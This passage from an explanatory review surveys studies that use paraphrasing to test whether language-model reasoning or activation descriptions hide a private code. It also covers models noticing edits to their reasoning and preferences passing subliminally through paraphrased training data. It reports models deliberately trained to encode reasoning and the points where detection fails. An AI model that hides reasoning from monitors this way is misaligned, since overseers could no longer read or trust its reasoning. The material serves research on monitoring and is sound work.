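*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to a language model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. A second model, which could not see the question, paraphrased only the beginning of the reasoning, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the first model would have repeated it. The first model then continued from the paraphrase and gave its answer.

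Accuracy with paraphrased reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original reasoning on almost all of the eight tasks. On most of them, though, reasoning had added little accuracy that paraphrasing could remove. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems, but on the other seven tasks it added less than five points or, in one case, lowered accuracy. The model was also much weaker than current ones and usually wrote only three to six sentences of reasoning, which leaves less room for anything unusual than the pages that current models produce.

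Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* later tested longer reasoning, which gave paraphrasing more chance to do harm. An older Claude model paraphrased 10,000 correct mathematical solutions written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers then trained one copy of the base model (the model before it had learned to reason at length) on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried hidden information that helped the model, the second copy should have been worse at mathematics, but the two were about equally accurate. Models trained to give no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning did matter.

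The researchers used training because paraphrasing the model's reasoning while it worked seemed to distract it. In an exploratory run, asking the model to break its thoughts into blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even with no rewording. A tester who paraphrased each block without running this control could easily have mistaken the drop in accuracy for evidence of a hidden code.

The paraphrases contained errors. In one solution, the model correctly works out that the answer is −2, then writes, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase has "This is wrong" before the same check. Accuracy held up despite such errors, which makes the result more convincing. Paraphrasing the solutions in separate chunks gave worse results, especially for small models, perhaps because the style was less consistent. The study covers only mathematics and one early version of one model,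 and a model's wording could still serve some purpose that doesn't affect whether its answers are right.

### A score for dependence on wording

Comparing accuracy can miss smaller effects, because a model may become much less sure of an answer and still give it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, instead measure how probable the model's original answer is before and after a paraphrase of its reasoning. They call the result *paraphrasability*:

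Para = (log p(paraphrased) − log p(original)) / −(log p(paraphrased) + log p(original)).

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as the original answer becomes impossible. A positive score means that the paraphrase made the answer more likely. Some examples show how it behaves:

| Probability with original reasoning | Probability with paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
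| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | −0.33 |
| 99% | 95% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 50% | −0.74 |

The fall from 99% to 95% in the third row would rarely change the model's answer, yet it scores twice as badly as a fall from 50% to 25%. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms, so it exaggerates small changes when the model starts out nearly certain. A tester should also look at the probabilities.

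Paraphrasability is one of three scores. The others measure what happens when the tester removes the reasoning or replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Together they should distinguish several ways in which written reasoning can mislead a reader:

| Role of the written reasoning | Remove it | Paraphrase it | Replace it with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary meaning leads to the answer | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
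| It uses a private code | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| The model works silently while writing something irrelevant | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| It justifies an answer the model already had | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

To test whether the scores work, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to have each fault. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved at most 18% of the time without reasoning and at least 92% of the time with it, so reasoning was needed. During training, they compared each version with the original model.

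Each score detected the fault it was designed for. Paraphrasability fell for the version trained to use a private code, and a second paraphrasing model gave similar results. But the signal faded as training continued, most visibly on one of the puzzles, so a developer who ran the test only at the end might have missed it. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities arose because these versions were hard to train without making them less accurate.

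This shows that the score can detect a code that a person would also notice, since the reasoning in that version looked plainly odd. It is weaker evidence that the score can detect subtle patterns in fluent prose. The paraphraser also could not preserve the meaning of a code it couldn't decode, and it might lose the meaning of an expert's unfamiliar shorthand too. A low score is therefore a reason to compare the text with its paraphrase.

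### Whether models notice the change

These tests assume that the model treats the paraphrase as its own reasoning. If it detected the edit, it might change its answer for that reason. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models from different developers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They altered half of the models' reasoning texts and asked the models to judge which ones had been altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

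When Napa and colleagues warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually a little above 50%, but often not significantly. For some models, it was below 50% when the change was a paraphrase. The models also often failed to notice when the second half of the reasoning had been deleted. Without a warning, they did no better than chance in early experiments. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they were noticing general oddities rather than recognising their own style.

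The models did even worse at finding a change. When told that one step had been paraphrased, they identified the right step only a few per cent of the time. They found an inserted, irrelevant step much more often, in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions.

This is reassuring for paraphrase tests on these models, with two reservations. Outsiders can't replace the reasoning of the leading commercial models, so Napa and colleagues could not test those models, which may be better at noticing changes to their reasoning. A model may also be affected by a change it doesn't report, as when Claude's accuracy fell after it had to divide its thoughts into blocks.

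### Descriptions of a model's internal state

In written reasoning, nobody knows exactly what the text ought to convey. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had a more direct measure. As a language model reads, it represents each word or word fragment internally as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *natural language autoencoder* turns one of these lists into words and back again:

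1. Researchers take an activation, h, from the model they want to study.
2. A second model, the *verbaliser*, receives h and writes a description of it in words.
3. A third model, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts both of these models to make ĥ closer to h.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. If h̄ is the average activation and E[ ] again means an average over many cases,

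FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

The top of the fraction is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and the bottom is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If these are 0.15 and 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not people can read the description, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished systems, for three Claude models, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

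The descriptions still looked like English, but readable text can carry more than its readable meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor and measured how far the FVE fell:

| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | Small drop |
| Shuffle its bullet points | Small drop |
| Translate it into French | Small drop |
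| Rewrite it to be coherent | Substantial drop |
| Summarise it in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

Translation is the most informative of these, because it replaces nearly every word. A code that depended on particular English words or on the order of the points should not have survived all three milder changes. The drops from those changes also did not grow as training continued, although longer training would have given the two models more chance to develop a code.

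Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count the two larger drops as signs of hidden content, because both changes remove ordinary content. A summary leaves out details, and the coherence rewrite removes claims that contradict each other. The reconstructor therefore gets less information, so the FVE should fall. That reading is fair, but it means these two changes can't rule out a code. The loss may have grown later in training, possibly because the descriptions had become more detailed and the changes removed more.

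False claims can still help the reconstructor. The verbaliser often invents specifics, such as a source that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention. A reader who knows the claim is false can still infer the subject from it. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated ones. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a description can be useful without being true, so the paraphrase test should not give anyone confidence in a description's individual claims.

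Another control keeps the text unchanged but uses a different reconstructor to read it. If the text relies on a code shared only by the verbaliser and the reconstructor trained with it, an independent reconstructor should find it of little use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each description with both the jointly trained reconstructor and an independent one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Anurin in which another model's reconstructor could still use the descriptions, but with a loss equal to about 20–60% of the gain from joint training. For one open model, joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, so a loss of this size would leave it between about 0.51 and 0.64. Some of the gain therefore seems specific to the models involved. A code is not the only possible explanation, since different models also represent the same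 ideas with different numbers.

### Questions about an internal state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalisers to answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. An ordinary rewording test, applied to these questions, gave worse results. What the researchers call simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

The rewording in their example does not preserve the meaning very well. One version asks why the assistant gave an answer, while the other asks whether it did so "out of ethical concern", which suggests a reason the model can simply accept. Part of the shift may therefore be a response to the hint. That is still a problem for anyone using such a model to investigate another, because the investigator's own suspicion may end up in the answer. The researchers think they probably made the problem worse by using a simple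 training method with one narrow set of questions.

### Paraphrases that pass on a preference

All of these studies test whether rewording loses something. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instead asked whether a faithful paraphrase can add something. Earlier work had shown that a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of owls, could pass it to a "student" copy of the same model by writing training data that seemed unrelated, such as lists of numbers. This is called *subliminal learning*.

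Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a teacher with no such instruction. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how many percentage points more often the student of the biased teacher chose the animal:

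| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (may be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

A student trained on thousands of insults to dolphins thus came to prefer dolphins, provided that a dolphin-loving model had paraphrased the insults. Training on text about dolphins does not by itself explain this, because with the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, not significantly more than the 31.8% before training.

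The biased teacher may have produced this effect by softening the sentences. Gisler and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that a judging model scored at 0.95 or below out of 1, and any paraphrase of an unrelated sentence that contained a word connected with the animal. A second judge rejected about 2% of what remained. Among the rejected paraphrases of insults to dolphins, they found seven with a softened or reversed meaning, or 0.3% of the accepted sample. In one, dolphins "competing violently" for mates became "passionately vying" for them. A few such cases seem unlikely to produce an effect of 18 points, but nobody checked the whole set by hand, and two language models could miss the same slight change of tone.

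Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations mostly in one direction. The shift slightly changes what the teacher writes on any subject, and a student that learns to imitate the text acquires a similar shift. This explanation of the transfer does not need softened sentences. Cancelling the shift while the teacher was writing almost entirely prevented the preference from passing to the student. Cancelling it in the trained student removed over half of the effect.

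Most of these experiments used lists of numbers, but Blank and colleagues report that the explanation also holds for paraphrases. It explains why such preferences rarely pass between different models, since the direction that represents a love of dolphins in one model may represent something else in another. Gisler and colleagues tested only preferences about animals and used a single model as both teacher and student.

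The dolphin paraphrases would pass most of the checks on meaning in use. They give a reader the same facts as the originals, lead to the same answers and, as far as the judges could tell, express the same attitude. But they have a different effect on a model trained to predict them word by word, because the model learns from the choice of words as well as from what the sentences say. Whether two texts count as the same therefore depends on how they will be used, and a standard that suits a library member may not suit training data.

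The result also affects the choice of paraphraser in the other tests. A paraphrase removes some of the original writer's habits but adds the paraphraser's own. If the same model writes, paraphrases and then reads the text, a pattern peculiar to that model could survive every step. Using an unrelated model as the paraphraser makes this less likely. The tester also has to measure the trait that might have been passed on. A student of the dolphin-loving teacher might do just as well at mathematics as any other, so a test of only its mathematics would miss any liking for dolphins it had picked up.
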